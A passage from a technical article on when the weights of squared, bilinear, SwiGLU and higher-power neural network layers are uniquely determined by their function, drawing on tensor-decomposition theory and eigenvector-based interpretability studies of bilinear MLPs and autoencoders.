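Two readout columns are parallel if one is a multiple of the other. With two outputs, this means that the ratio between the two readout weights is the same for both neurons. Any two neurons with parallel readout columns can be mixed without changing the function, regardless of the rest of the layer, because together they act like two neurons with one output. The mixing is a rotation if the columns point the same way and a boost if they point in opposite directions.

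Neurons whose columns are not parallel cannot mix in this way if all the read-in vectors are linearly independent. For more than two outputs, we replace $S_1$ and $S_2$ with two random linear combinations of all the $S_j$. Neurons with non-parallel columns then have different ratios with probability one, so the eigenvector calculation still works. If there are fewer neurons than inputs, we replace $S_2^{-1}$ with a pseudoinverse.

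Cai and Li (2017), in *Perturbation Analysis for Matrix Joint Block Diagonalization*, state an exact condition for uniqueness in simultaneous diagonalization. Applied to a layer with as many neurons as inputs and an invertible $W$, it requires for every pair of neurons $i$ and $l$ that

$$|p_i|^2\,|p_l|^2-(p_i^\top p_l)^2\neq0 ,$$

which holds exactly when $p_i$ and $p_l$ are not parallel. A zero column counts as parallel to every other.

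The rule also covers the one-output network, since columns with a single entry are always parallel. When only some columns are parallel, the neurons that share a direction form a group, and the function determines the quadratic form that each group computes but not the neurons within it. A layer of 100 neurons with independent read-in vectors has 4,950 dimensions of rotations and boosts if it has one output, 450 if it has ten groups of ten parallel columns, and none if no two columns are parallel. *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor* (2018) gives conditions under which the decomposition into such groups is unique, where each term combines one column with a matrix of a given rank.

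### The layer as a three-way array

If there are more neurons than inputs, the read-in vectors are linearly dependent and the eigenvector calculation no longer applies. For these layers, we stack the matrices $S_1,\dots,S_k$ behind one another to form a three-way array, a block of numbers with three indices. Its entries are

$$T_{jlm}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_{ij}\,w_{il}\,w_{im},$$

where $j$ labels the output and $l$ and $m$ label inputs. Each neuron contributes one simple term, a product of a readout weight and two read-in weights. An array that is a single non-zero product of this kind has rank one, and writing an array as a sum of as few rank-one terms as possible is called a CP decomposition (for "canonical polyadic"). As Usevich and colleagues point out, the neurons are unique up to trivial symmetries exactly when the decomposition, with its two equal factors $w_i$, is unique.

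This form of the problem predates its use for neural networks. *Generic uniqueness conditions for the canonical polyadic decomposition and INDSCAL* (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2014) traces it to a model by Carroll and Chang in which the slices are distance matrices. It is also used to separate mixed signals, where the slices are covariance matrices and there may be more sources than sensors, just as a layer may have more neurons than inputs.

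The best-known uniqueness theorem, by Joseph Kruskal, depends on a stricter version of matrix rank. The Kruskal rank of a list of vectors is the largest number $\kappa$ such that every $\kappa$ of them are linearly independent. The vectors $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$, $(0,0,1)$ and $(1,1,0)$ have ordinary rank 3 because the first three are linearly independent, but their Kruskal rank is 2 because the first, second and fourth are linearly dependent.

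Let $\kappa_W$ be the Kruskal rank of the read-in vectors and $\kappa_P$ that of the readout columns. For $n$ squared neurons, Kruskal's theorem guarantees a unique decomposition if

$$2\kappa_W+\kappa_P\ \ge\ 2n+2 .$$

The theorem rules out every other decomposition into $n$ terms, including those whose two input factors differ. *On the Uniqueness of the Canonical Polyadic Decomposition of third-order tensors* (2013) notes that such conditions apply to symmetric slices if we ignore the symmetry. The condition also applies to particular weights, not just generic ones, but checking it for a trained layer takes a lot of computation because the number of subsets to test grows combinatorially.

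Usevich and colleagues extend the condition to any power $z^r$ and work out what it requires of an architecture. For generic weights, the Kruskal rank is as large as the matrix dimensions allow. A network with $d$ inputs, $n$ neurons and $k$ outputs, with $d$ and $n$ at least 2, is then globally identifiable if

$$r\ \ge\ \frac{2n-\min(n,k)}{\min(n,d)-1}.$$

Their running example has three inputs, two squared neurons and two outputs. The right-hand side of the condition is $(4-2)/(2-1)=2$, which the square's exponent just meets. The weights are unique up to trivial symmetries whenever the two read-in vectors are independent and the $2\times2$ readout matrix is invertible, that is, its columns are not parallel. More generally, the condition covers every squared layer with at least two neurons, at least two outputs and no more neurons than inputs.

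### How wide a layer can be

Beyond a certain width, extra outputs no longer help. Quadratic forms in $d$ variables have $d(d+1)/2$ coefficients, so no more than that many squares $(w_i^\top x)^2$ can be linearly independent. In a wider layer, some combination of the activations is zero for every input:

$$\sum_ic_i\,(w_i^\top x)^2=0 .$$

For any fixed vector $v$, adding $c_iv$ to each readout column $p_i$ then leaves all outputs unchanged. This is why Usevich and colleagues give $d(d+1)/2$ as an upper limit on the width of an identifiable layer of squares.

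The read-in vectors can move as well. Once the squares span all quadratic forms, we can change the read-in vectors slightly and still choose readouts that give the same outputs. This already happens at a width of exactly $d(d+1)/2$. With two inputs that width is three, so consider read-in vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. For every non-zero $t$,

$$(x_1+x_2)^2=\left(1-\tfrac1t\right)x_1^2+(1-t)\,x_2^2+\tfrac1t\,(x_1+tx_2)^2 .$$

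The third read-in vector can therefore turn from $(1,1)$ to $(1,t)$ if the readout columns become $p_1+(1-\tfrac1t)p_3$, $p_2+(1-t)p_3$ and $\tfrac1tp_3$. This works for any number of outputs.

With few outputs the limit is lower. After we set aside one scale per neuron, the network has $n(d+k-1)$ free weights, while its $k$ quadratic forms have $k\,d(d+1)/2$ coefficients. Continuous families are unavoidable if the first number is larger, so an identifiable layer needs

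$$n\ \le\ \frac{k\,d(d+1)}{2(d+k-1)} .$$

For two outputs, the right-hand side is exactly $d$. The eigenvector method therefore works at every width that two outputs can support.

Meeting this bound is not always enough. *Secant varieties of Segre-Veronese varieties P^m x P^n embedded by O(1,2)* (2008) describes a computer search over layers with up to 11 inputs and 11 outputs, which found only exceptions that were already known. One of these exceptions has four inputs, five neurons and three outputs. It has as many free weights as coefficients, 30 of each, but the functions it can compute do not fill the space of coefficients, so the generic fiber has a continuous direction besides rescaling.

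Another exception has four inputs, six neurons and five outputs, with 48 free weights for 50 coefficients. We can find the hidden freedom by choosing a $4\times4$ matrix $M$ so that the curve $w(t)=M(1,t,t^2,t^3)^\top$ passes through all six read-in vectors, up to scale, which is possible for generic vectors. The square $(w(t)^\top x)^2$ has degree six in $t$, so the squares of all vectors on the curve lie in a seven-dimensional space. The five outputs span a five-dimensional subspace of it. Each six-dimensional subspace that contains the outputs corresponds to a degree-six equation in $t$, whose six roots give six neurons that can compute every output. These subspaces form a one-parameter family, and near the original one all six roots remain real, so the neurons can move along the curve together without changing the outputs.

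For layers with hidden biases, the same counts apply with $d+1$ in place of $d$.

### A layer four times as wide as its input

Feed-forward layers in transformers often have $d$ inputs, $4d$ neurons and $d$ outputs. For plain squared neurons, Kruskal's theorem doesn't cover this shape because it only applies up to a width of $\tfrac32d-1$. The general condition of Usevich and colleagues would require an activation of degree above 7. Domanov and De Lathauwer prove a better bound for symmetric slices, but with $d$ outputs it stays below $2d$. Another of their theorems covers a width of $4d$ for nine or more inputs, but it requires at least $4d$ outputs.

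Results from algebraic geometry fill the gap. Taveira Blomenhofer and Casarotti (2023), in *Nondefectivity of invariant secant varieties*, prove a uniqueness bound for a large family of decompositions. For a squared layer with $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs, it guarantees global identifiability up to a width of

$$\frac{d^2(d+1)}{2(2d-1)}-2d ,$$

which includes $4d$ from 23 inputs upwards.

A combination of two theorems does better still. Doležálek and Ken (2025), in *Secant varieties of Segre-Veronese varieties P^m×P^n embedded by O(1,2) are non-defective*, report a result by Abo that there are no exceptions to the parameter count when inputs and outputs are equal in number. And Massarenti and Mella (2022), in *Bronowski's conjecture and the identifiability of projective varieties*, show that the decomposition into $n$ terms is generically unique if the parameter count leaves room for $n+1$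 terms and correctly predicts the dimension for that number. (They also require a smoothness-type condition, which these layers satisfy.)

| Result | Largest width covered for 64 inputs and 64 outputs | Covers width $4d$ with $d$ outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Kruskal's condition | 95 | never |
| Domanov and De Lathauwer | 116 | never |
| Taveira Blomenhofer and Casarotti | 920 | from 23 inputs |
| Massarenti and Mella, with Abo's theorem | 1,047 | from 15 inputs |

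The last threshold is sharp. With 14 inputs, 56 neurons and 14 outputs, the layer has 1,512 free weights for 1,470 coefficients, so at least 42 dimensions of equivalent weights remain besides rescaling. With 15 inputs, 60 neurons and 15 outputs, it has 1,740 free weights for 1,800 coefficients, and generic weights are unique up to trivial symmetries. The two theorems combined here concern complex weights, but they carry over to real ones because the exceptional weights satisfy polynomial equations that generic real weights do not satisfy.

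Such a layer needs far fewer than $d$ outputs. Eight are too few at any input size, since the $4d(d+7)$ free weights always outnumber the $4d(d+1)$ coefficients of eight quadratic forms. Nine are enough with 65 or more inputs. This follows from Massarenti and Mella's uniqueness theorem and a result by Abo and Brambilla, which Doležálek and Ken quote. Abo and Brambilla's result is that, for $k$ outputs, the parameter count is correct up to $k(d-k+2)/2$ neurons if $d$ is large enough compared with $k$.

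### Nearly parallel readouts

Trained readout columns may be almost parallel without being exactly so. The theorems then still guarantee unique neurons, but a rotation changes the function very little. Take two neurons, rescale them so that their readout columns have length 1, and let $\varepsilon$ be the angle between the columns. Let $m$ be the unit vector halfway between them and $q$ the unit vector perpendicular to $m$ in their plane. If $u$ and $v$ are the neurons' weighted sums, the pair computes

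$$\cos\tfrac\varepsilon2\,(u^2+v^2)\,m+\sin\tfrac\varepsilon2\,(u^2-v^2)\,q .$$

A rotation of the two neurons preserves $u^2+v^2$. If it turns them by an angle $\theta$ and the new weighted sums are $u'$ and $v'$, the other factor becomes

$$u^2-v^2=\cos2\theta\,(u'^2-v'^2)+2\sin2\theta\,u'v' .$$

New readouts can reproduce the term with $u'^2-v'^2$ exactly. The mixed term remains, but it has the small factor $\sin\tfrac\varepsilon2$, so the squared error grows only as $\sin^2\tfrac\varepsilon2$. A given rotation produces about 180 times less squared error when the columns are 6 degrees apart than when they are perpendicular. Columns that point in almost opposite directions have a similar near-symmetry, with a boost instead of a rotation.

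Small errors in the function can therefore cause large errors in the recovered neurons. In the example above, change the second readout column from $(2,1)$ to $(2,1.96)$. The columns are now 0.6 degrees apart, and

$$S_2=\begin{pmatrix}2.96&0.04\\0.04&5.96\end{pmatrix}.$$

If an estimate of $S_2$ has zeros in place of the two off-diagonal entries of 0.04, the eigenvectors of $S_1S_2^{-1}$ become $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. These differ from the true read-in vectors by 45 and 27 degrees. With the original column $(2,1)$, an error of the same size turns the recovered vectors by less than half a degree.

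The signal-processing literature measures this risk by the modulus of uniqueness, the largest absolute cosine between any two of the vectors that correspond here to readout columns. *A new algorithm for complex non orthogonal joint diagonalization* (2013) cites earlier work showing that recovery gets worse as this modulus approaches 1. Cai and Li use their uniqueness condition to bound how far noise in the matrices can move the solution.

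During training, the loss is nearly flat along the rotation, so gradient descent corrects errors in that direction slowly. Weight decay on both layers also favors the eigenvectors of the quadratic form that the pair would compute if its columns were exactly parallel. When $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the lower penalty can outweigh the small loss from a wrong rotation, and the weights that minimize loss plus penalty may lie closer to those eigenvectors than to the neurons that fit the data exactly.

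A wide layer with two outputs always has nearly parallel columns, because the columns lie in a plane, and among $n$ lines through the origin of a plane, some two are at most $180/n$ degrees apart. For 100 neurons, that is 1.8 degrees. Reducing many outputs to two combinations for the eigenvector method causes the same crowding, even if the full columns are far apart. *Pencil-based algorithms for tensor rank decomposition are not stable* (2018) proves that every algorithm of this two-matrix type is numerically unstable for some open set of arrays, even when each of its steps is stable. Diagonalizing all $k$ matrices together keeps the information that separates the columns.

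## Bilinear layers: products of two linear readings

A bilinear layer gives each hidden neuron two read-in vectors, $w_i$ and $v_i$, and multiplies the two weighted sums instead of squaring one:

$$f(x)=P\big((Wx)\odot(Vx)\big)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\,(w_i^\top x)(v_i^\top x).$$

The rows of $W$ and $V$ are the read-in vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A squared neuron is the special case $v_i=w_i$. Every output is still a quadratic form, so much of the earlier algebra still applies. However, a single bilinear neuron's weights can be rescaled in more ways than a squared neuron's, although its function determines the directions of both read-in vectors.

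### Interaction matrices

To look at one output direction, we weight the outputs by a vector $u$. Then $u^\top f(x)=x^\top Bx$ with

$$B=\sum_i(u^\top p_i)\,w_iv_i^\top .$$

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, call such a matrix an interaction matrix, because its entries give the weight of each product of two inputs. It is usually not symmetric. For a neuron with $w=(1,2)$, $v=(3,0)$ and readout 1, it splits as follows:

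$$wv^\top=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\6&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\3&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&-3\\3&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The last matrix is antisymmetric, meaning that its transpose is its negative, and it contributes $-3x_1x_2+3x_2x_1=0$. The same happens for any antisymmetric $A$: the number $x^\top Ax$ equals its own transpose $x^\top A^\top x=-x^\top Ax$, so it is zero. Only the symmetric part affects the output, and from here on "interaction matrix" means this part:

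$$Q=\tfrac12\sum_i(u^\top p_i)\,(w_iv_i^\top+v_iw_i^\top).$$

Two bilinear layers compute the same function if and only if they have the same symmetric interaction matrix for every output. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to compare whole networks by their weights.

Without biases, the layer gives $x$ and $-x$ the same output. Biases enter through a constant input of 1, as with squares.

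### The symmetries of one neuron

Multiplying $w$ by $\alpha$, $v$ by $\beta$ and $p$ by $\gamma$ leaves the neuron's function unchanged whenever $\alpha\beta\gamma=1$. This gives two continuous parameters per neuron, compared with one for a squared neuron. Swapping $w$ and $v$ in any individual neuron also leaves its function unchanged. *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention* (Breslow, 2026) describes both the opposite scaling of the two readings and the swap.

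A single neuron has no other symmetries. If its function isn't zero everywhere, it vanishes exactly on the planes $w^\top x=0$ and $v^\top x=0$. Any other bilinear neuron with the same function must vanish on the same planes, so its read-in vectors are multiples of $w$ and $v$ in some order. This also follows from the unique factorization of polynomials, because linear factors are irreducible.

The scales behave during training much as they do for squared ReLU. The loss doesn't change when $w$ grows and either $v$ or $p$ shrinks by the same factor, so the gradients satisfy $w^\top g_w=v^\top g_v=p^\top g_p$. Gradient flow therefore conserves both $|w|^2-|v|^2$ and $|w|^2-|p|^2$. Weight decay at an equal rate on all three vectors shrinks both differences exponentially, so $w$, $v$ and $p$ approach the same length.

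### A product is a difference of two squares

Let $s=\tfrac12(w+v)$ and $t=\tfrac12(w-v)$. Then

$$(w^\top x)(v^\top x)=(s^\top x)^2-(t^\top x)^2 .$$

A bilinear neuron with readout column $p$ is thus equivalent to two squared neurons with columns $p$ and $-p$. These columns are parallel, so the pair has the symmetries of $O(1,1)$. To see what they do to the product, stretch $w$ by $e^\theta$ and shrink $v$ by the same factor. Since $w=s+t$ and $v=s-t$, the new half-sum and half-difference are

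$$s'=\cosh\theta\;s+\sinh\theta\;t,\qquad t'=\sinh\theta\;s+\cosh\theta\;t ,$$

which is a boost. Swapping $w$ and $v$ leaves $s$ alone and turns $t$ into $-t$, which is a reflection. Together with a sign change of both vectors, the stretches and the swap generate the whole of $O(1,1)$.

The earlier example $x_1^2-x_2^2$ equals $(x_1+x_2)(x_1-x_2)$, so one bilinear neuron with $w=(1,1)$ and $v=(1,-1)$ can compute it. The boost from that example corresponds to doubling $w$ and halving $v$:

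| | As two squares: $s$ and $t$ | As a product: $w$ and $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ | $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ |
| One boost | $(1.25,\,0.75)$ and $(0.75,\,1.25)$ | $(2,2)$ and $(0.5,-0.5)$ |
| Ten boosts | $(512.0005,\,511.9995)$ and $(511.9995,\,512.0005)$ | $(1024,1024)$ and about $(0.001,-0.001)$ |

Both columns show the same functions and the same group. In the first, the boosts turn both vectors towards $(1,1)$, while in the second they change only the vectors' lengths. Every boost stretches or shrinks two directions without turning them, and a bilinear neuron stores exactly those two as its weights.

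The eigenvectors of a neuron's interaction matrix are yet another pair of vectors. For a readout of 1, they are

$$\frac{w}{|w|}+\frac{v}{|v|}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{w}{|w|}-\frac{v}{|v|},\qquad\text{with eigenvalues}\quad\tfrac12\left(w^\top v\pm|w||v|\right).$$

One eigenvector bisects the angle between the two readings and the other is perpendicular to it, so neither points along a reading unless $w$ and $v$ are parallel. Recovering $w$ and $v$ from the diagonalized form requires rewriting it as a product.

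### When neurons mix

Neurons with parallel readout columns can mix, by the same rule as for squares, but in a larger group. If $m$ bilinear neurons have parallel columns and all $2m$ read-in vectors are linearly independent, they amount to $m$ positive and $m$ negative squares. Their symmetry group at fixed readouts is $O(m,m)$, which has $m(2m-1)$ dimensions, and only $m$ of these are stretches of individual neurons. For two neurons that leaves four dimensions of real mixing, including this one:

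$$x_1x_2+x_3x_4=x_1(x_2+t\,x_3)+x_3(x_4-t\,x_1)\qquad\text{for every }t.$$

At $t=0$, the first neuron multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ and the second multiplies $x_3$ by $x_4$. At $t=1$, the first neuron's second reading is $x_2+x_3$. In a network with one output, all readouts are parallel, so individual products are no easier to identify than individual squares.

If no two columns are parallel and the layer has at most half as many neurons as inputs, the function determines generic weights up to rescaling, swaps and reordering. It determines each neuron's quadratic form, and factoring that form gives $w$ and $v$.

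Kruskal's theorem does not apply directly to wider layers, because it starts from the full three-way array with entries $\sum_ip_{ij}w_{il}v_{im}$, and the function fixes only the symmetric part of that array. For three-way arrays, the theorem requires the Kruskal ranks of $W$, $V$ and $P$ to add up to at least $2n+2$. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition for arrays of any order.

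A layer with two inputs, two neurons and two outputs shows the difference. Generic weights satisfy the condition, since $2+2+2=6$. Yet each neuron has four free weights after we set aside the scales, which makes eight in all. Two quadratic forms in two variables have only six coefficients, so at least two dimensions of equivalent weights remain, whereas squared neurons in a layer of this size are unique.

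The same count for $d$ inputs and $k$ outputs gives an upper limit on the width of an identifiable bilinear layer:

$$n\ \le\ \frac{k\,d(d+1)}{2(2d+k-2)} .$$

A layer with as many outputs as inputs and a width four times its input size exceeds this limit when it has 22 or fewer inputs, and is within it when it has 23 or more. Being within the limit doesn't prove uniqueness, as the exceptional squared layers showed.

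### Reading a layer through eigenvectors

Pearce and colleagues don't look for the neurons at all. They choose an output direction $u$, compute its interaction matrix $Q$ from the weights, and diagonalize it:

$$u^\top f(x)=\sum_j\lambda_j\,(e_j^\top x)^2 ,$$

where the $e_j$ are perpendicular unit eigenvectors and the $\lambda_j$ their eigenvalues. This is exact and needs no data. Keeping only the terms with the largest $|\lambda_j|$ gives the best approximation of $Q$ for that number of terms.

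If the eigenvalues are distinct, $Q$ determines the eigenvectors up to sign. Two layers with the same function therefore have the same eigenvectors, even if their neurons are very different. A drawback of choosing $u$ is that it replaces each readout column $p_i$ with the single number $u^\top p_i$, so the layer becomes a one-output network with all the rotations and boosts of that case.

### Image classifiers

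Pearce and colleagues first tested the method on small classifiers for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Each network has a linear embedding, one bilinear layer and a linear classification head. The head's row for a given class serves as $u$. All but a small fraction of the eigenvalues were close to zero. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors matched the horizontal stroke at the top in different positions, and the next two matched the bottom part. Negative eigenvectors matched shapes that count against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right.

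The pictures depend on how one trains the network. Without regularization, the eigenvectors put weight on stray pixels near the edge of the image, a sign of overfitting. Adding Gaussian noise to the training inputs removed these and made the eigenvectors look more like digits. Weight decay reduced the number of important eigenvalues but hardly changed the eigenvectors. (On noise the paper contradicts itself: the main text has it lowering the number of important eigenvalues, while the measurements in the appendix show a rise.)

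Models of equal size from separate training runs had similar top eigenvectors, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9 (angles of 37 and 26 degrees), and the similarity was higher for larger models. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier version of the work, matched each eigenvector with the closest one from another run. The similarities were about 0.9 for roughly the top five eigenvectors per digit, but only 0.5 to 0.6 between models with embeddings of 30 and 300 dimensions.

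This agreement reflects the embeddings that the training runs produced, as well as the functions they learned. The eigenvectors don't depend on the choice of neurons, but they are vectors in the embedding space, and the pictures project them back to pixels. Applying an invertible matrix after the embedding and undoing it in $W$ and $V$ leaves the whole network's function the same, but it can change the projected eigenvectors unless the matrix is orthogonal (up to scale).

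Truncation gives stronger evidence that a few terms suffice. In the earlier paper, keeping ten eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by less than 1%. In the later one, Pearce and colleagues report a drop of about 0.01% with only a handful. They also built image masks from the eigenvectors for particular digits, without running the network. A mask for the digit 3 lowered accuracy more than randomly shuffled copies of it did and pushed the errors towards 3, so these directions influence the output.

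Pearce and colleagues tested the method on a public challenge with a known answer, in which a classifier had to label an image "true" if it resembled either a hidden target image or that image's negative. They trained a bilinear network on this task, and the difference between its two outputs had one large eigenvalue, whose eigenvector showed the target. The task suits the method unusually well, because the square of a linear reading is the same for a pattern and its negative. The task also required biases, which their other models did not have.

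### The sentiment-negation circuit

In a language model, only the last layer has classes that can supply $u$, so Pearce and colleagues took their directions from sparse autoencoders. These are networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. They trained the autoencoders on the inputs and outputs of the bilinear layers in a six-layer transformer with 33 million parameters, which had been trained on short children's stories.

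In layer 4 they found two output features that are active on words like "not" and "never". One raises the probability of positive words such as "good", the other of negative words such as "bad", and their directions are almost opposite, with a cosine of $-0.975$. They call the first one "not-good". Its strongest interactions pair an input feature for negation with an input feature for negative sentiment. Neither kind of input feature has much effect alone, so the output feature works roughly like a logical AND.

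The interaction matrix of this feature has two outlying eigenvalues, $0.62$ and $-0.66$. If $a$ and $b$ are the readings along the two eigenvectors, the identity for a difference of squares gives

$$0.62\,a^2-0.66\,b^2\approx(0.79\,a+0.81\,b)(0.79\,a-0.81\,b).$$

So the two-eigenvector approximation is a single bilinear neuron whose two readings are about 92 degrees apart. This product form explains the AND. Pearce and colleagues found that a sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so one of the two factors is close to zero. A negation feature makes that factor non-zero. The product form is also easier to understand than the eigenvectors, because each eigenvector mixes sentiment with negation.

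The approximation had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, and 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active. A correlation of 0.76 accounts for about 58% of the variance, which leaves much of the computation outside these two directions. Pearce and colleagues also say they cherry-picked the circuit.

### How many eigenvectors a feature needs

For a broader sample, they approximated the output features of three bilinear transformers at about two thirds of their depth. One was the story model, and the other two, with 162 and 335 million parameters, were trained on web text. The average correlation was about 0.65 with one eigenvector and rose steadily as they added more. With two, most features had a correlation above 0.75. These figures count only inputs on which the feature is active, because noise dominates on the other inputs and correlations there are generally lower.

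The result also depends on the autoencoder. Five autoencoders with larger dictionaries were trained on the largest model, each for twice as long as the one before. The average correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. A low correlation can therefore mean that the autoencoder needs more training, even if its reconstruction error already looks good.

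| Relative training time of the autoencoder | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Mean correlation, two eigenvectors | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

Pearce and colleagues name two main limits of their method. First, it needs meaningful output directions, and in deep models these come from autoencoders trained on a dataset, so the method then depends on data as well as weights. Pearce and colleagues can also extract dominant output directions from the weights alone. For MNIST, the first such direction roughly separated digits with vertical strokes from those with horizontal ones. Second, eigenvectors have to be perpendicular, and meaningful features may not be.

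A small example shows the distortion. Suppose that an output is the sum of two squares whose readings are 53 degrees apart:

$$x_1^2+(0.6\,x_1+0.8\,x_2)^2 .$$

The eigenvectors point along $(2,1)$ and $(1,-2)$, with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4. They are the rescaled sum and difference of the two readings, and neither is a reading the network uses. Only further output directions that weight the two squares differently can identify the original readings. Pearce and colleagues suggest that a sparse decomposition of the whole layer could remove the requirement that the vectors be perpendicular.

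### Bilinear autoencoders

Later work uses bilinear layers to study ordinary models. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) replaces the single directions of a sparse autoencoder with products of two readings, so that each latent (an entry of the code) is $z_i=(l_i^\top x)(r_i^\top x)$. The decoder reconstructs the matrix $xx^\top$ of all products of two activations instead of $x$ itself. This matrix is the same for $x$ and $-x$, so the reconstruction doesn't determine the sign of $x$.

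*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of latent on the 0.8-billion-parameter language model Qwen 3.5. An atomic latent is one product, a composite latent mixes about 16 of 16,384 products on average, and a quadratic latent may mix all of them. In every layer tested, quadratic latents gave the lowest reconstruction error and atomic latents the highest. In layer 18, five dimensions captured most of the structure of a typical composite latent, while quadratic latents spread over many more.

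Some composite latents are easy to describe. One is active on particular years, and another is positive on "for" in "for example" and negative on "for" elsewhere. Dooms and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether removing such a latent changes the model's behavior.

They also compared autoencoders that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty. Individual latents agreed by only 15 to 50%, while the spaces they span agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. A rotation symmetry would produce part of this pattern. The matrix $\mathcal W$ maps the entries of $xx^\top$ to the latents, and the reconstruction depends on it only through $\mathcal W^\top\mathcal W$. As with squared neurons of equal readout, replacing $\mathcal W$ by $R\mathcal W$ for an orthogonal matrix $R$ leaves this product unchanged. With quadratic latents, the mixing weights can absorb any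 such $R$, so only the sparsity penalty can favor one set of latents over another. The symmetry can't be the whole explanation, because the disagreement was especially large for composite latents, whose sparse mixing rules out most rotations.

### Gated layers in deployed models

Widely used language models, including those built like Llama, have SwiGLU layers instead. Each neuron computes $p\,\mathrm{SiLU}(w^\top x)\,(v^\top x)$, where $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)=z/(1+e^{-z})$. The nonlinearity removes most of the symmetries of a bilinear neuron. Doubling the gate reading $w^\top x$ from 1 to 2 more than doubles SiLU, from 0.73 to 1.76, so no change of $v$ or $p$ can compensate for every input. Swapping $w$ and $v$ would preserve the output only if $\mathrm{SiLU}(a)\,b=\mathrm{SiLU}(b)\,a$ for all $a$ and $b$, and Breslow shows that essentially only linear activations satisfy this.

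| Neuron | Rescaling that keeps the function | Swap | Continuous parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| square | $w$ against $p$ | – | 1 |
| bilinear | $w$, $v$ and $p$, with total factor 1 | yes | 2 |
| ReLU gate on $w$ | the same, with a positive factor for $w$ | no | 2 |
| SwiGLU | $v$ against $p$ | no | 1 |

*Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) give the remaining SwiGLU rescaling, which multiplies the ungated reading $v$ by $c$ and divides the readout by $c$. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that this rescaling changes training even though it leaves the function unchanged, because it divides the gradient of $v$ by $c$ and multiplies the readout's gradient by $c$. When the gate readings are small, SiLU is close to $z/2$, so the layer nearly has the symmetries of a bilinear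 one.

Bilinear layers have so far appeared mainly in research models, where they seem to perform only slightly worse than SwiGLU. Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer models on children's stories. After the same number of epochs, the final loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU, which needed 6% fewer epochs to match the bilinear loss. After the same training time, the losses were 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.336 with SwiGLU. Riggs, in *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, trained models of about 500 million parameters and found the two layers practically equal. Riggs adds that frontier deployment would be unlikely if bilinear layers had a much worse scaling trend, say by half. The experiments don't settle how the layers scale.

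The gap in loss is larger for image classifiers. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (Abohwo and Mosen, 2025) reports a test loss on MNIST of 0.143 for bilinear layers and 0.073 for SwiGLU, although both reached 97.8% accuracy. The paper's gated activation reduced the loss to 0.083, and the most important eigenvectors of a layer using it had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those of a bilinear layer. But such a layer isn't quadratic, so its eigenvectors don't give its output exactly.

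An existing SwiGLU model may also be convertible to a bilinear one. The SwiGLU gate is the case $\beta=1$ of $z/(1+e^{-\beta z})$, which becomes the linear function $z/2$ at $\beta=0$. Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama while lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens, then trained it for another 280 million tokens. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy fine-tuned with its gates intact, and the gap was still shrinking. At $\beta=0$, every neuron regains the second scaling symmetry and the symmetry under swapping its two linear readings.

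## Cubes, higher powers and mixed polynomials

Neurons that compute cubes or higher powers don't mix the way squared and bilinear neurons do, even with a single output. When an activation adds several powers, the lower powers mainly restrict rescaling, and biases can partly undo this restriction.

### Why only squares rotate

Let $k$ be the power, so that each neuron computes $(w_i^\top x)^k$, and let $d$ still be the number of inputs. Suppose that there are $r$ neurons with readout 1 and linearly independent read-in vectors. The vector of weighted sums $z=Wx$ then takes every value in $\mathbb{R}^r$. Now mix the neurons slightly, by replacing $z$ with $z+\varepsilon Az$ for some matrix $A$ and a small number $\varepsilon$. To first order, the output $\sum_iz_i^k$ changes by $\varepsilon k\sum_iz_i^{k-1}(Az)_i$, so a continuous symmetry needs

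$$\sum_{i}\sum_jA_{ij}\,z_i^{k-1}z_j=0\qquad\text{for every }z .$$

For $k=2$, the product $z_1z_2$ appears twice in this sum, with coefficients $A_{12}$ and $A_{21}$. The two terms cancel if $A_{21}=-A_{12}$. This leaves one free number for each pair of neurons, and these numbers generate the group $O(r)$.

For $k=3$, the entry $A_{12}$ multiplies $z_1^2z_2$, while $A_{21}$ multiplies $z_1z_2^2$. These are different monomials, so they can't cancel, and both entries have to be zero. The same holds for every higher power. That leaves the diagonal entries, which can be non-zero only if the readouts change to compensate. This is ordinary rescaling.

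A rotation by 45 degrees, for example, turns $x_1^3+x_2^3$ into

$$\left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^3+\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^3=\frac{x_1^3+3x_1x_2^2}{\sqrt2},$$

which is a different function.

Differentiation connects this to the rule for several outputs. The derivative of a cubic network with respect to input $l$ is

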